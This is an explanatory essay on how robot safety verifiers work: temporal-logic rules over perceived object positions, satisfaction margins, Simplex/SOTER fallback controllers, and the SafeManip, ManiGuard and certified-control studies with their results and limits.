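# Learned perception and fixed safety verifiers in robots: how to divide them, and who sets the limits

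## How a robot safety check works, from camera image to verdict

A robot safety check takes a robot's recorded or proposed behaviour and returns a verdict on whether it stays within set limits. Test laboratories use such checks to score a robot before anyone relies on it. On a working robot, a bad verdict can stop the arm. In much current research, the program that picks the robot's actions, called the policy, is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. No engineer specified those movements, so reading the program will not show whether the arm will touch a vase, and the check has to examine the behaviour itself.

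The verifier is the part of the check that returns the verdict. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 verifiers, defines a verifier as a mapping from a context (observations, a goal, perhaps an instruction) and a candidate behaviour to a score. It sorts verifiers into four families by the source of the judgement: people, written rules, trained models or the policy's own internal signals. A fixed verifier applies criteria that someone wrote before the run and does not learn.

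### A table to clear

For example, a robot may have to clear a table that holds some plates, a full cup, a laptop and a vase. The laptop and the vase are the protected set, the things the robot must leave unharmed or unchanged. The check has two conditions. The first is that neither the laptop nor the vase may move more than 5 cm from its starting position. This is an invariant, a condition that must hold at every moment of the run. The second is a pass/fail test on the outcome, which requires all the plates to be in the sink at the end.

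Meeting one condition does not guarantee meeting the other. A robot that never moves keeps the invariant but leaves every plate on the table. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested policies in *MANIGUARD*, a simulated test suite of household tasks. For policies with no training on those tasks, 78–83% of runs looked safe, but many were safe only because the robot never touched anything relevant. Among runs where it did, 30–54% broke a safety condition. Successful runs can also be unsafe. Among the policies they trained on the tasks, 6–21% of successful runs broke a safety condition on the way to the goal.

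The two conditions also leave out the cup. The robot could tip it over the laptop and would still pass the check, as long as the laptop stayed put and the plates reached the sink.

### From pixels to predicates

The check starts with sensor data, typically a colour image plus a distance for each pixel. A recogniser, a learned model that turns sensor data into statements about objects and their positions, has to find the laptop in it. Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, lays out a common route. A detector takes a text description such as "laptop" and proposes a region of the image. A second model then picks out the pixels that belong to the object, because a box around a laptop also contains a good deal of table. Geometry does the rest. For a pixel at (u, v) with measured depth D, the point in front of the camera is

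p = D · K⁻¹ · (u, v, 1)ᵀ

where K is a matrix of the camera's optical parameters. A rotation R and a shift t then carry the point into the coordinates of the room: p_room = R · p + t. Averaging the laptop's points gives a position. Do this in the opening frame and again in each later one, take the distance between the two positions, and the result is a displacement. Say it comes to 3.2 cm.

The arithmetic is simple, but its result is reliable only if the recogniser found the right pixels and the object in frame 400 is the same laptop as in frame 1. As Quartey points out, detecting an object repeatedly does not establish that it is the same object. The system also has to match each new detection to an earlier object.

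The next step turns measurements into predicates, which are true-or-false statements about the scene at one moment. Working out whether a predicate is true is called grounding. Grounding "The laptop is within 5 cm of its starting place" takes only one comparison. "The plate is in the sink" is harder, because a plate falling past the rim is inside the sink for a few frames. *SAFEMANIP* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that checks recorded simulator runs, handles a similar case by building the predicate "settled" from four tests on the same frame. An object is settled if something supports it, the support is of a suitable kind, the object is almost still relative to that support (under 5 cm per second, with a limit on rotation as well), and the gripper is more than 1 cm clear of the object.

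Raw readings also flicker. The benchmark runs at 20 frames a second, or 50 milliseconds per frame, and contact between finger and plate can disappear for one frame even though the gripper still holds the plate. Huang and colleagues therefore update their record of which object the gripper holds only after a new reading has lasted five frames.

### From predicates to a rule over time

A predicate covers one moment and a run has thousands, so the rule needs a way to talk about time. Temporal logic, a formal language that a program can check, supplies three basic operators:

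- *Always p*: p is true in every frame of the run.
- *Eventually p*: p is true in at least one frame before the run ends.
- *p until q*: q becomes true in some frame, and p is true in every frame before that.

The invariant for the table is "always (laptop within 5 cm and vase within 5 cm)". The plate test needs no temporal operator because it uses only the last frame. It therefore takes little compute, but it can't detect a violation that is later undone. If the arm shoves the vase 9 cm and later knocks it back, a check on the final state passes, while the "always" check fails from the frame in which the vase exceeded the 5 cm limit.

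Under the definition above, "until" requires q to become true at some point. Suppose the rule says that the gripper holds a plate until the plate is in the sink. A run that ends with the plate still safely in the gripper breaks this rule, because the plate never reached the sink. Peng and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both use a weaker version that doesn't require q to become true.

To apply a formula, software compiles it into a small state machine. The one for the invariant has two states, "fine so far" and "violated". At each frame the machine takes in the current predicates. If both are true it stays where it is; if either is false it moves to "violated", and no arrow leads out again. The plate-carrying rule needs three states:

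| Current state | What the predicates show | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | The gripper has closed on a plate | Carrying |
| Carrying | The plate is in the sink | Waiting |
| Carrying | The grip has failed and the plate is not in the sink | Violated |
| Violated | Anything | Violated |

In every other case, the machine stays in its current state. That state holds everything about the past that matters to the rule, so the machine never needs the whole recording.

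A machine in the "violated" state stays there and cannot count a second violation, so Huang and colleagues reset it after the robot has recovered. A rule that something must "eventually" happen, with no time limit, can fail only at the last frame, so they add a deadline of 100 frames, or five seconds. Neither change addresses the larger problem that the machine relies on a recogniser to identify objects. If the recogniser has mistaken a tray for the laptop, the machine will apply the rule correctly, but to the tray.

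### The threshold and the margin

The threshold is the number at which a measured quantity changes the verdict, here 5 cm. A plain yes or no throws away how close the robot came to it, and many verifiers therefore compute a satisfaction margin, which for an upper limit is the limit minus the measured value. With the laptop at 3.2 cm:

5 cm − 3.2 cm = +1.8 cm

A positive margin means that the robot kept the condition, a negative one that it broke it. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) gives the general rules: for "value at most limit" the margin is limit minus value, and for two conditions joined by "and" it is the smaller of the two margins. For "always", the margin of the run is the smallest margin at any time step, as *Optimizing Demonstrated Robot Manipulation Skills for Temporal Logic Constraints* (2022) sets out. A run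 at the table might look like this:

| Moment | Laptop moved | Vase moved | Smaller margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 cm | 0 cm | +5.0 cm |
| Robot lifts the first plate | 1.1 cm | 0.4 cm | +3.9 cm |
| Elbow brushes the laptop | 3.2 cm | 0.4 cm | +1.8 cm |
| Last plate in the sink | 2.9 cm | 0.6 cm | +2.1 cm |

The run is scored by its worst moment, which gives +1.8 cm. If the vase had moved 6.5 cm at any point, the score would have been −1.5 cm, no matter how well the rest of the run went.

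The margin matters most once a robot has exceeded a limit. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which scores simulated runs after they finish, gives the example of a 200-newton limit on contact force, where a yes-or-no verdict treats a 201-newton touch and a 500-newton blow alike. Because a margin in newtons can't sensibly be compared with one in centimetres to find the smaller, the benchmark divides each violation by a fixed scale. For objects that the robot should not disturb, the limit is 5 mm and the severe end of the scale is 10 mm, so a push of 8 mm scores (8 − 5) / (10 − 5) = 0.6.

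That 5 mm limit is ten times tighter than the one at the table, and the laptop's 3.2 cm violates it by 27 mm. The robot's action and the recogniser's measurement are the same in both cases; only the threshold differs. Fan and colleagues note that at 50 mm their condition no longer separates a touch from a push. The measured quantity matters as much as the number. *PACT* (2026) also sets a limit of 5 cm, but on how far an object falls.

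### After the run or during it

How a verdict can be used depends on whether it arrives before or after the robot acts. A verifier that scores finished runs works from a recording, so it can run slowly, but it can't prevent damage. It produces a number for a report or a label for training data. A runtime check works on the live robot and can block or replace an action before the arm carries it out. Wan and colleagues describe filters that override the policy's command whenever it would take the robot out of an allowed region, and others that let an action through only if the arm could still stop in time.

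Peng and colleagues call their verifier a runtime monitor because it processes each frame during the run. It is not a runtime check in the sense used here, because it never intervenes and the robot carries on after a violation.

Checking actions at runtime is harder than scoring them afterward, because blocking an action is pointless once the laptop has moved 5.1 cm. The check has to apply the rule to a forecast of where the laptop will be, or keep the arm far enough away that it can't move the laptop. How much warning the margin gives depends on the hazard. In the simulated runs that Fan and colleagues scored, breaches of a force limit were typically over within 200 milliseconds and the margin declined little beforehand, so a runtime check that waited for the force margin to shrink would usually act too late.

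### Known positions and estimated ones

Most of the verifiers described so far run in simulation, and there the first half of the chain disappears. A simulator stores the position of every object because it needs those positions to compute the physics. The evaluator in *SafeStage* (2026), for example, takes object poses, contacts and displacements straight from the simulator and returns a yes-or-no verdict. No recogniser is involved, and 3.2 cm is simply the displacement. (Forces are less trustworthy than positions even here. Fan and colleagues caution that their simulator smooths out brief impacts.)

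A real robot can only estimate the displacement. If the recogniser can be off by 1 cm either way, a reading of 3.2 cm means the true displacement is between 2.2 and 4.2 cm, so the laptop is within the limit regardless. A reading of 4.6 cm means it is between 3.6 and 5.6 cm, so the laptop could be within the limit or over it. One remedy is to subtract the possible error from the margin before judging. This requires a reliable figure for the error, which conformal calibration can derive from the recogniser's mistakes on held-out data.

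Perception can also miss an object entirely, as when a stack of plates hides the vase. Quartey stresses that failing to detect an object is not evidence that it is gone. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor and Kapoor, 2026) describes the learned modules that turn camera data into predicates as often brittle and computationally demanding. Huang and colleagues leave the move to hardware for later work and say that it would have to measure how perception errors degrade the verdicts. The recogniser took no part in the simulation, so a good record there is evidence about the rules but provides almost no evidence about the recogniser.

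### Two ways to be wrong

In a false accept, the check passes an unsafe behaviour. Suppose the plates hide the vase and the recogniser keeps reporting the vase's last known position. If the arm then pushes the vase to the edge of the table, the measured displacement stays at zero and the margin stays at +5 cm.

A false reject occurs when the check fails a safe behaviour. Suppose the same plates hide the left half of a laptop 32 cm wide. The average position of the visible points shifts 8 cm to the right, so the check reports a violation although nobody has touched the laptop.

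How much harm a false accept or a false reject does depends on what the verdict is for. Wan and colleagues observe that when engineers use verdicts to choose training data, a false accept teaches the policy to repeat a failure, while a false reject only wastes a usable example. In a runtime check, they note, an error can damage hardware. With a person at the table, it could also cause an injury. A false reject at runtime stops the robot with the plates still out, which is a minor problem once but a serious one if it happens at every meal. Subtracting a larger error allowance from the margin reduces false accepts but increases false rejects, so a designer has to decide how bad each one is before setting the allowance.

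Published error rates are easy to misread because papers use "false positive" in opposite senses. Wan and colleagues use it for a bad run that the verifier accepts, while Huang and colleagues use it for a violation that the verifier reports wrongly. The two kinds of error also require different evidence. Huang and colleagues had a person review all 81 violations that their verifier flagged in recordings of human operators, and the reviewer confirmed every one, which is good evidence against false rejects. To check for false accepts, the reviewer looked at only 19 cases that the verifier had passed. All 19 held up, but a sample that small could easily miss an error that occurs one time in twenty.

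In the table example, someone had already decided whether a learned model only locates the laptop or also judges whether 3.2 cm is acceptable. Someone had also set the limit at 5 cm and put the laptop and the vase, but not the cup, on the protected list. The main views differ on which steps to hand to a learned model and on who should choose the limits and the protected list.

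## The view that learned models should report facts and fixed rules should judge

On this view, a recogniser only reports facts, such as that the laptop is 3.2 cm from where it started. A rule that someone wrote beforehand then compares that distance with a 5 cm threshold and returns the verdict, without using a learned model.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue for this division in robots, drones and self-driving cars. They want foundation models, the large pretrained networks behind much current perception, to serve as "constrained assistants rather than trusted oracles". They note that safety requirements concern objects, distances and the order of events, not pixels. Perception models should therefore build an explicit list of objects and relations, a "symbolic world model", and all later components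 should work from that list. Engineers can then focus on the part of the system where "correct" can be defined. A rule such as "always (laptop within 5 cm)" needs only a one-line definition, whereas nobody can write down what it would mean for a large vision-language model to be correct.

The practical case for fixed rules is that people can inspect and test them. A kitchen manager who has never trained a network can read "do not lift the jar until its lid is on" and object to it. An auditor can feed in an invented run in which the laptop moves 5.1 cm and see whether the check fails it. Two laboratories that apply the same rule to the same recorded simulator run will get the same answer, because the verdict depends only on the rule and the recording. When a run fails, the monitors that Peng and colleagues built also report which condition was broken and at which time step.

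The rule also stays the same when the policy changes. Laboratories constantly retrain policies and want to know whether the new version is safer. If they checked for violations with a network that they had also updated, a drop in violations could come from the change to the policy or the change to the network.

### Simplex: a second controller to fall back on

A rule that only scores recordings can work alone, but a rule that protects a working robot also needs something that can take control. Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019) point out in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* that a monitor can only detect a fault. By then, no command may be able to save the robot. For example, a drone one metre from a wall and approaching it at 10 metres per second hasn't crashed yet, but it is probably too close to avoid the wall.

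The usual answer is the Simplex architecture, which engineers proposed in 1994 for trying out new controllers on safety-critical machines. An advanced controller, which may be a neural network, normally drives the robot and performs well, but nobody has verified it. A second, safe controller is simple enough to verify but usually slower. A decision module checks the robot's state at short intervals and chooses which controller's commands reach the motors.

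The hard part is when to switch. The decision module has to act while the robot is still in the recoverable region, the set of states from which the safe controller can bring it back. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, worked this out for a pole balanced on a rotating arm. The state x of that system has four numbers, two angles and two angular speeds. They computed a matrix P such that the safe controller should be able to rescue the pole from any state with

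xᵀ P x < 1

The left-hand side is 0 at perfect balance and grows as the pole moves away from it. When it reaches 1, the safe controller takes over. The neural network gets control back only when the value has fallen below 0.1, because with a single threshold, control could switch back and forth many times a second.

Even here the guarantee has weaknesses. The team sampled the boundary of the region in simulation, varying the model's parameters by 5%, and the safe controller recovered from every state they tested, but they note that sampling can't give absolute assurance. Strictly, the decision module should test the predicted next state instead of the current one. The team left that step out because computing time was tight, their region was a cautious estimate and testing the current state never caused a problem in their experiments.

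### SOTER and the switch back

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) turns Simplex into a programming framework for robots, with a general rule for switching between the advanced controller and the safe one. The decision module runs once every Δ seconds. While the advanced controller is in charge, the module computes Reach(s, ∗, 2Δ), the set of states the robot could reach from its current state s within 2Δ seconds under any commands (∗). If any of those states lies outside the safe region, the safe controller takes over. The advanced controller regains control once the robot is inside a smaller region, called "safer", from which no commands could take it out of the safe region within 2Δ seconds.

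The module looks 2Δ ahead because it checks only once every Δ seconds. If it finds nothing wrong and leaves the advanced controller in charge, as little as Δ of the margin may be left at the next check. If it switches then, the safe controller, which runs at least once every Δ, will still run before the margin is gone. With a look-ahead of only Δ, the robot could reach the wall at the moment of the next check.

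Suppose, for example, that a drone needs 12% of a full charge to land from the greatest permitted height, and that the most wasteful flying possible uses 3% in 2Δ. The drone must then start to land when its charge drops below 15%. In the framework's version, the advanced controller regains control only once the battery is above 85%.

Most of what Desai and colleagues have to prove concerns the safe controller. If the robot starts anywhere in the safe region, this controller must keep it there indefinitely. It must also bring the robot into the "safer" region in finite time, because otherwise control will never switch back to the advanced controller. The advanced controller can be anything, as long as it runs often enough and its commands come from a known set. A team could retrain it every night without redoing the proof. For people who hold this view, the main attraction is that the guarantee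 doesn't depend on understanding the neural network.

Desai and colleagues tested the framework on a surveillance drone. The stock controller in its autopilot flew fast, overshot at speed and produced paths that ran into obstacles. On a course through four waypoints, the average times were:

| Controller in charge | Time | Risk of collision |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced controller only | 10 seconds | Yes |
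| Both, with the decision module | 14 seconds | Excluded, if the proof's assumptions hold |
| Safe controller only | 24 seconds | Excluded, if the proof's assumptions hold |

In a longer simulated test, the drone flew for 104 hours and about 1,505 km between random points in a model city. Safe controllers took over 109 times to avert a possible failure, but the advanced controllers flew the drone more than 96% of the time. The drone crashed 34 times, about once every three hours.

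In every crash, the decision module had switched to the safe controller, but the computer did not run that controller soon enough for the drone to recover. The proof assumes the controller will run in time. Desai and colleagues expect a real-time operating system, which guarantees when each program runs, to prevent these crashes, but they had not yet tried one. The proof also assumes that position estimates are accurate within known bounds, and the test city had no wind or moving obstacles. The experiment is good evidence for the switching logic, but it also shows that the drone can crash when the proof's assumptions don't hold.

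### Several hazards, and rules with a memory

A robot usually has more than one thing to avoid. *SOTER on ROS* (Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues, 2020) moved the SOTER framework to the Robot Operating System, a widely used software platform, and tested it on two simulated delivery robots. Each robot had three monitors, which watched the battery, the edge of the permitted area and the risk that the robots would collide. Each monitor had its own safe controller, so the designers had to decide which would run if two monitors raised an alarm together. They put collisions first, the boundary second and the battery last. A fixed rule can apply such a ranking consistently, but somebody still has to choose it. The designers did so by hand and describe a systematic method as future work.

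The drone's rules concern only its present state. Many household rules depend on what has already happened, such as whether the lid went on before the jar left the table. Abate and colleagues handle these by tracking the robot's physical state together with the state of a small state machine that represents the temporal-logic rule. Whether the robot can recover depends on both. For example, whether an arm holding a jar in mid-air has already broken the rule may depend on whether the lid is on.

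The method also lets the advanced controller leave the region that the safe controller covers, as long as it can show a way back. At each step, the advanced controller proposes a series of commands, and the decision module simulates them. If the series ends back in the covered region without breaking the rule, the robot carries out the first command and stores the rest as an escape route. If the advanced controller later fails to produce a valid series, the robot follows the stored route, and the safe controller then keeps control permanently. SOTER, by contrast, can return control to the advanced controller after a switch.

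Abate and colleagues restrict the method to rules that, if broken, are broken at a definite moment, such as "Never move the laptop more than 5 cm." This excludes "Eventually put every plate in the sink," which a safe controller could guarantee only if it could clear the table itself. Simplex can therefore enforce the invariant from the table example but can't ensure that the robot passes the test on the outcome.

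### Two partitions on one computer

Giving the safety software its own processors is one way to prevent the late scheduling that caused the crashes in the SOTER simulations. Nesti and colleagues do this with a hypervisor, a layer of software that runs directly on the hardware and divides one computer into isolated partitions. The neural network runs under Linux in what they call the rich domain, along with the large software libraries it needs. Those libraries are also the most likely targets for an attacker. The decision module, the safe controller and the motor commands are in the safe domain.

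For the balancing pole, the safe domain has one processor core, 256 MB of memory and a real-time operating system. The network can reach the motor only through this domain. The decision module also checks that a fresh command has arrived from the network, so a delay in Linux counts as a fault even if the pole is still upright. In 10,000 measurements, the slowest full cycle took 3.98 milliseconds, just under the limit of 4.

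The team then built the same arrangement on a wheeled rover that drives itself down a corridor. As the rover nears a wall or an obstacle, the safe domain caps its speed at 1.5 metres per second, then at 1, and finally stops it until a human operator acknowledges the stop. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the stop command followed within one sensor cycle of 100 milliseconds. In another trial the researchers doubled the network's speed commands to imitate an attacker, though they concede that this was not a proper cyber-attack. The rover still finished the course, with the caps limiting its speed near the walls.

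The rover's safety check uses lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance directly, and no camera or learned model. It reduces the readings to three clearances, one straight ahead and one at 45 degrees to each side. Nesti and colleagues chose lidar because distance estimates from cameras are less accurate and learned components are hard to certify. Shivakumar and colleagues likewise suggest a safe controller that depends only on reliable sensors.

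This works in a corridor, where everything is an obstacle, but it would not work at the table, where the arm has to pick up the plates and leave the vase alone. A distance reading does not distinguish a plate from a vase, so a rule that treats them differently needs a recogniser.

### SafeManip: rules about kinds of object

Huang and colleagues wrote richer rules of this kind for their benchmark, *SAFEMANIP*. The benchmark only scores runs and has no safe controller to fall back on, but it covers hazards that three distances could not capture, such as touching a clean bowl after handling raw chicken. Its verifier has three layers.

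The bottom layer is a database of 262 kinds of object and kitchen fixture, with 60 properties such as raw, fragile and microwavable. Some properties come from the simulator's records, some from simple deductions (uncooked meat is raw) and some from a language model whose suggestions were checked. The middle layer uses these properties and the simulator's physical state to compute 52 predicates, such as "the gripper holds the object". The top layer has 20 temporal-logic rules in eight categories, from collisions to food hygiene.

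The rules refer to properties rather than particular objects. The hygiene rule applies to anything raw and anything clean, so it covers a new kind of meat as soon as someone enters the meat's properties.

The layers also allow the same rules to be used in different simulators. Huang and colleagues applied them in RoboCasa365, which has full kitchens, and LIBERO, which has tabletop scenes. The rules refer only to predicates by name, so moving to another simulator means writing a new middle layer that computes predicates with the same names. RoboCasa365 supplies the speed of each object, and the predicate for "still" requires less than 5 cm per second. In LIBERO, the code compares positions in successive frames. At 20 frames a second, the same limit becomes 2.5 mm per frame, and the rule that uses "still" does not change.

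Rules with the same wording can still cover less in a new setting. Six of the 20 rules never apply in LIBERO, which has no raw food or taps. The collision rule is also coarser, because LIBERO does not record which objects each task allows the robot to touch.

### The grasp rule as a state machine

A fixed rule that sounds obvious can take a lot of work to get right. The simple rule for a stable grasp is that whenever the gripper holds an object, the grasp stays stable until the gripper releases it. Huang and colleagues found that this version wrongly fails some runs and wrongly passes others. It fails a run that ends while the gripper is still holding the object, because a strict "until" requires the release to happen. It can also pass a run in which a plate slips out and lands on the counter, because the software registers the landing as a release.

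They replaced it with two rules. One covers the time during which the robot holds the object. In each frame the software predicts where the plate should be if it were fixed rigidly to the gripper, and the plate has slipped if its actual position is off by 3 cm or more, or its angle by 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees). The state machine, with the recovery condition in the last row, looks like this:

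| Current state | What the predicates show | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | The gripper has closed on a plate | Holding |
| Holding | The gripper no longer holds the plate | Waiting |
| Holding | The plate has slipped | Violated |
| Violated | The plate moves with the gripper again, or the gripper no longer holds it | Waiting, with one violation on record |

Because the machine resets in this way, the benchmark can also measure how long each violation lasted.

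The other rule requires the hold to end in a deliberate release, meaning that either the gripper is opening at that moment or something already supports the plate. Because contact readings can flicker, the rule ignores a gap if the gripper never moved clear of the plate and the grasp resumes. This rule matters because the slip test restarts its prediction from each frame. A plate that slides slowly through the fingers never moves 3 cm in a single frame, so the slip test misses it and only the release rule can register the fall.

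### What the fixed rules found

Huang and colleagues tested seven policies on 40 LIBERO tasks and five of those policies on 50 RoboCasa365 tasks. Each policy ran 50 times per task, for a total of 26,500 runs in the main comparison. Policies broke at least one rule in 29% to 42% of their runs on RoboCasa365 and in 3% to 27% on LIBERO. The share of RoboCasa365 runs with a violation rose from 12% for single-step tasks to 60% for the longest tasks.

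Counts per run can mislead, because a robot that does more has more chances to do harm. The benchmark therefore also divides violations by opportunities, which are moments when a rule applies, such as the start of a grasp. Failed runs had 1.7 to 7 times as many violations per opportunity as successful ones, but every policy's successful runs included some violations. The pattern reversed in plating and serving tasks, where successful runs had about 0.10 violations per opportunity, compared with 0.06 overall. Some policies evidently reached the goal by pushing through obstacles.

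Whether better policies are also safer depends on the benchmark. On LIBERO, policies with higher success had fewer violations per opportunity, almost without exception (a correlation of −0.99). On RoboCasa365 the correlation was +0.66, which would mean that better policies were less safe. Huang and colleagues emphasize this reversal, but it rests on five policies and is not statistically significant. I think the result gives no sign that more skilled policies are safer in the harder kitchens, but it doesn't show that they are less safe either.

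Their comparison of training methods is more informative. It used versions of a single model, Nvidia's GR00T N1.5, that differed only in training: general pretraining, demonstrations of the target tasks, or both in turn. Success rates ranged from 17.8% to 54.7%, while violations per opportunity stayed between 0.049 and 0.055, with differences within statistical error. Total violations fell by 26%, but so did the number of opportunities.

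The average stayed flat, but some individual rates changed. The more capable versions dropped or lost their grip on objects less often (from 0.044 to 0.025 violations per opportunity) but failed more often to get food or liquid into the right container (from 0.038 to 0.082). Rates hardly changed for collisions and unsafe starts to an action, which make up 88% of all opportunities. The comparison is meaningful only because all three versions were held to the same 20 rules.

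### ManiGuard, and violations that the robot did not cause

Peng and colleagues divide the work the same way in *MANIGUARD*. Software compiles their rules into state machines before the policy first acts, and no learned judge takes part. Unlike Huang and colleagues, they do not reset a machine after a violation, so each run gets a single verdict. They also designed their 200 tasks around the safety conditions, so that in each one a robot can complete the task unsafely or fail it safely.

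They used the same state machines to select training data, keeping only demonstrations that finished the task and broke no rule. After training on these, a model called π0.5 broke a rule in 21% of the runs in which it touched a relevant object, down from 54%. This seems to conflict with the flat line for GR00T, but the studies differ in several ways: the untrained π0.5 almost never completed a task, Peng and colleagues count runs while Huang and colleagues count opportunities, and only Peng and colleagues filtered the demonstrations for safety. The filtering may well explain the improvement, but neither study tested its effect separately. Across all four trained models, 21–42% of the runs in which the model touched a relevant object still broke a rule.

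Telling a policy the safety rules is evidently no substitute for checking whether it follows them. Peng and colleagues trained three models with the safety condition left out, written in English, or written as a formula. On tasks with a jar that needs its lid, both written forms made every model safer. With the English version, the safe share of π0.5's runs with contact rose from 61% to 74%. On stacking tasks, the English version lowered that share from 70% to 62%, and neither written form helped all three models.

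Any verifier also has to distinguish violations the robot caused from those already present when the run began, such as a cup lying on its side. Peng and colleagues screen starting scenes for such violations, and they count a run as unsafe only if the first violation comes at or after the arm's first contact with a relevant object.

Read literally, that rule has a gap. The machine records only the time of the first violation, so if one condition is already broken before contact, the run counts as safe even if the robot then breaks another. This made no difference in their experiments, because the first violation always came after first contact. Anyone who reads the definition can find the gap and propose a fix, which is much harder with a flaw in a network's weights. Huang and colleagues use a narrower rule that ignores a contact present in the opening frame until those two objects separate,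 and counts every other contact from the start.

### When a camera has to supply the facts

The main objection to this evidence is that it leaves out learned perception. Both benchmarks read objects and contacts directly from the simulator, so they do not test whether fixed rules still give sound verdicts when a recogniser supplies the facts. The Simplex experiments also do not test this, because they either assume the position estimate is correct or use a sensor that needs no recogniser.

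Peng and colleagues ran three of their policies on a real arm, with 30 runs in each of 12 conditions matched to simulated ones. Their state machines work only on simulator data, so the human operator judged safety instead. Success rates in simulation and reality were strongly correlated (0.91), but violation rates were almost uncorrelated (0.09). It is unclear whether the approximate matching of scenes or the change of judge caused this mismatch, but a violation rate from simulation is a poor guide to the rate on hardware.

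According to Huang and colleagues, a hardware version would need force and contact sensors to ground the predicates about collisions and grasps, tracking of objects, doors and drawers to ground those about containers and cupboards, and object recognition to supply properties such as "raw". The time windows that smooth out flickering readings would also need retuning against real physics.

Two features of the rules suggest that recognition errors could quickly make the verdicts unreliable. An "always" rule fails on a single bad frame, and a one-minute run at 20 frames a second has 1,200 frames. If a recogniser wrongly reported a violation in one frame out of a thousand, independently each time, only about 30% of perfectly safe runs would pass. Requiring several bad frames in a row would fix this, but it would not help with errors that last, such as when a stack of plates hides the vase for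 ten seconds. The rules also depend on the property database. If the recogniser labels raw chicken as cooked, the hygiene rule is never applied, and the record will show neither a violation nor a fault in the rule.

Zheng and colleagues accept that perception errors will reach the symbolic world model and that better perception alone can't remove them. They propose a contract between the recogniser and the rules, under which the recogniser would report each object with its uncertainty, the supporting evidence and the conditions under which the report should hold. If those conditions fail, it would return "unknown". Tests would then establish how much uncertainty to allow before a runtime check intervenes. They say this threshold would rest on empirical evidence and not a formal guarantee, so the whole system is less certain than its central rule.

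Someone also has to specify what the rule does when a fact is "unknown". A natural answer, from Simplex, is to hand over to the safe controller, which works if that controller doesn't need the missing fact. The rover's doesn't, because it only has to stop. An arm that loses track of the laptop while holding a full cup can freeze for as long as its grip lasts, but it needs to know where the laptop is to put the cup down safely.

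## The view that the verifier should check the sensor evidence itself

A fixed rule's verdict is just as definite when the recogniser has mistaken a tray for the laptop as when it is right. Some engineers therefore want the verifier to check the recogniser's output against sensor data before relying on it.

*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) argues that a self-driving car's verifier should check the sensor evidence itself. Simplex takes the advanced controller out of the trusted base, the part of a system that has to work for the system to be safe, but leaves perception in. The paper argues that perception in a car is more complicated and more error-prone than control. Engineers also can't prove perception correct, because it has no exact specification and its neural networks are too large for proof software. Proofs take a lot of work even for ordinary code. The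 operating-system kernel seL4 has about 10,000 lines, and its proof took about 200,000 lines and 25 to 30 person-years.

Road testing is a poor substitute. Jackson and colleagues cite an estimate that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do. Any change to the code would invalidate the result.

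### Three demands on a monitor

Jackson and colleagues rejected the obvious remedy of giving the monitor a simple perception system of its own, though they found it attractive at first. They want a monitor to be verifiable (small enough to prove correct), sensitive (able to prevent accidents in a wide range of ordinary conditions) and tolerant (able to let safe actions through). A monitor could be perfectly sensitive by never letting the car move, or perfectly tolerant by never intervening, but being both takes sophisticated perception, which makes the monitor too complex to verify.

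In their example, a lidar beam bounces off a snowflake just as it does off a bumper. If the monitor brakes whenever 10% of the readings are close, heavy snow could stop the car on an empty road, but the monitor would not brake for a motorcycle that fills less than 10% of the view. A limit of 90% would let the car drive through snow, but would also let it hit most obstacles. A filter that recognises snow would help with both problems, but somebody would then have to verify the filter.

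### A certificate for a clear road

Jackson and colleagues propose a design called certified control, which is based on the idea that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, as with a sudoku. The main controller can use any neural networks, but with each proposed action it must submit a certificate. This contains sensor readings that show the action is safe and sometimes an interpretation of them. The sensors sign their readings cryptographically, so the controller can select which readings to submit but can't alter or invent any. A small monitor checks the certificate and, if the certificate fails, blocks the action or substitutes a safer one.

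For driving straight ahead, the procedure is as follows:

1. The controller discards lidar points with few close neighbours, because snowflakes are scattered and solid objects produce clusters.
2. It sorts the remaining points into horizontal rows and submits them with the car's stopping distance and a rectangle that represents the cross-section of the lane.
3. The monitor checks that every point is at least the stopping distance away.
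4. It projects the points onto an upright plane at the stopping distance d. For a point at forward distance f, this means multiplying the sideways and vertical coordinates by d / f.
5. It checks that the points span the rectangle from side to side and from top to bottom.
6. It checks that no gap between neighbouring points, or between neighbouring rows, exceeds a set limit.

A beam that reaches a distant point has crossed empty space on the way. If neighbouring points in a row are at most 10 cm apart, anything wider than 10 cm and tall enough to cross a row must have blocked at least one beam. That beam's point would then be too close and fail the distance check. If the controller left the point out, the resulting gap would fail the last check. The monitor can therefore catch a controller that misclassifies a branch as snow, without having to classify objects itself.

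The team proved by hand that the monitor's code carries out these checks. They also used Z3, an automatic theorem prover, to confirm the argument about gaps for a single line of up to about 100 points.

However, their stated limit on an obstacle's height is slightly too low. They add the permitted spacing between rows to the permitted deviation of a point from its row, which gives 12 cm for rows 10 cm apart and a deviation of 2 cm. But the points in one row could all be 2 cm too low and those in the row above 2 cm too high, which leaves a gap of 14 cm. The limit should therefore include the deviation twice. The Z3 check couldn't reveal this error because it covered only one dimension.

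The monitor has 32 lines of code, and the controller software that produces the certificate has 2,162. This ratio of almost 70 to one slightly exaggerates the difference, since all but 98 of the controller's lines belong to two general-purpose libraries. But this controller used no machine learning, and a production system would be far larger.

The team tested the design on a one-tenth-scale racecar. They dropped confetti in front of it to simulate snow, and the monitor accepted the certificate when the way ahead was clear. They then altered the filter so that it wrongly discarded points from plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches. The monitor found the gap and rejected the certificate. The team does not report the number of runs or the false-alarm rate for these demonstrations. The lidar unit also did not sign its readings. The team only timed several signing methods, the fastest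 of which signed and verified 100 points in 1.4 milliseconds. The tests are therefore evidence that the monitor can catch a mistaken controller, but not that it can catch one that fakes lidar data.

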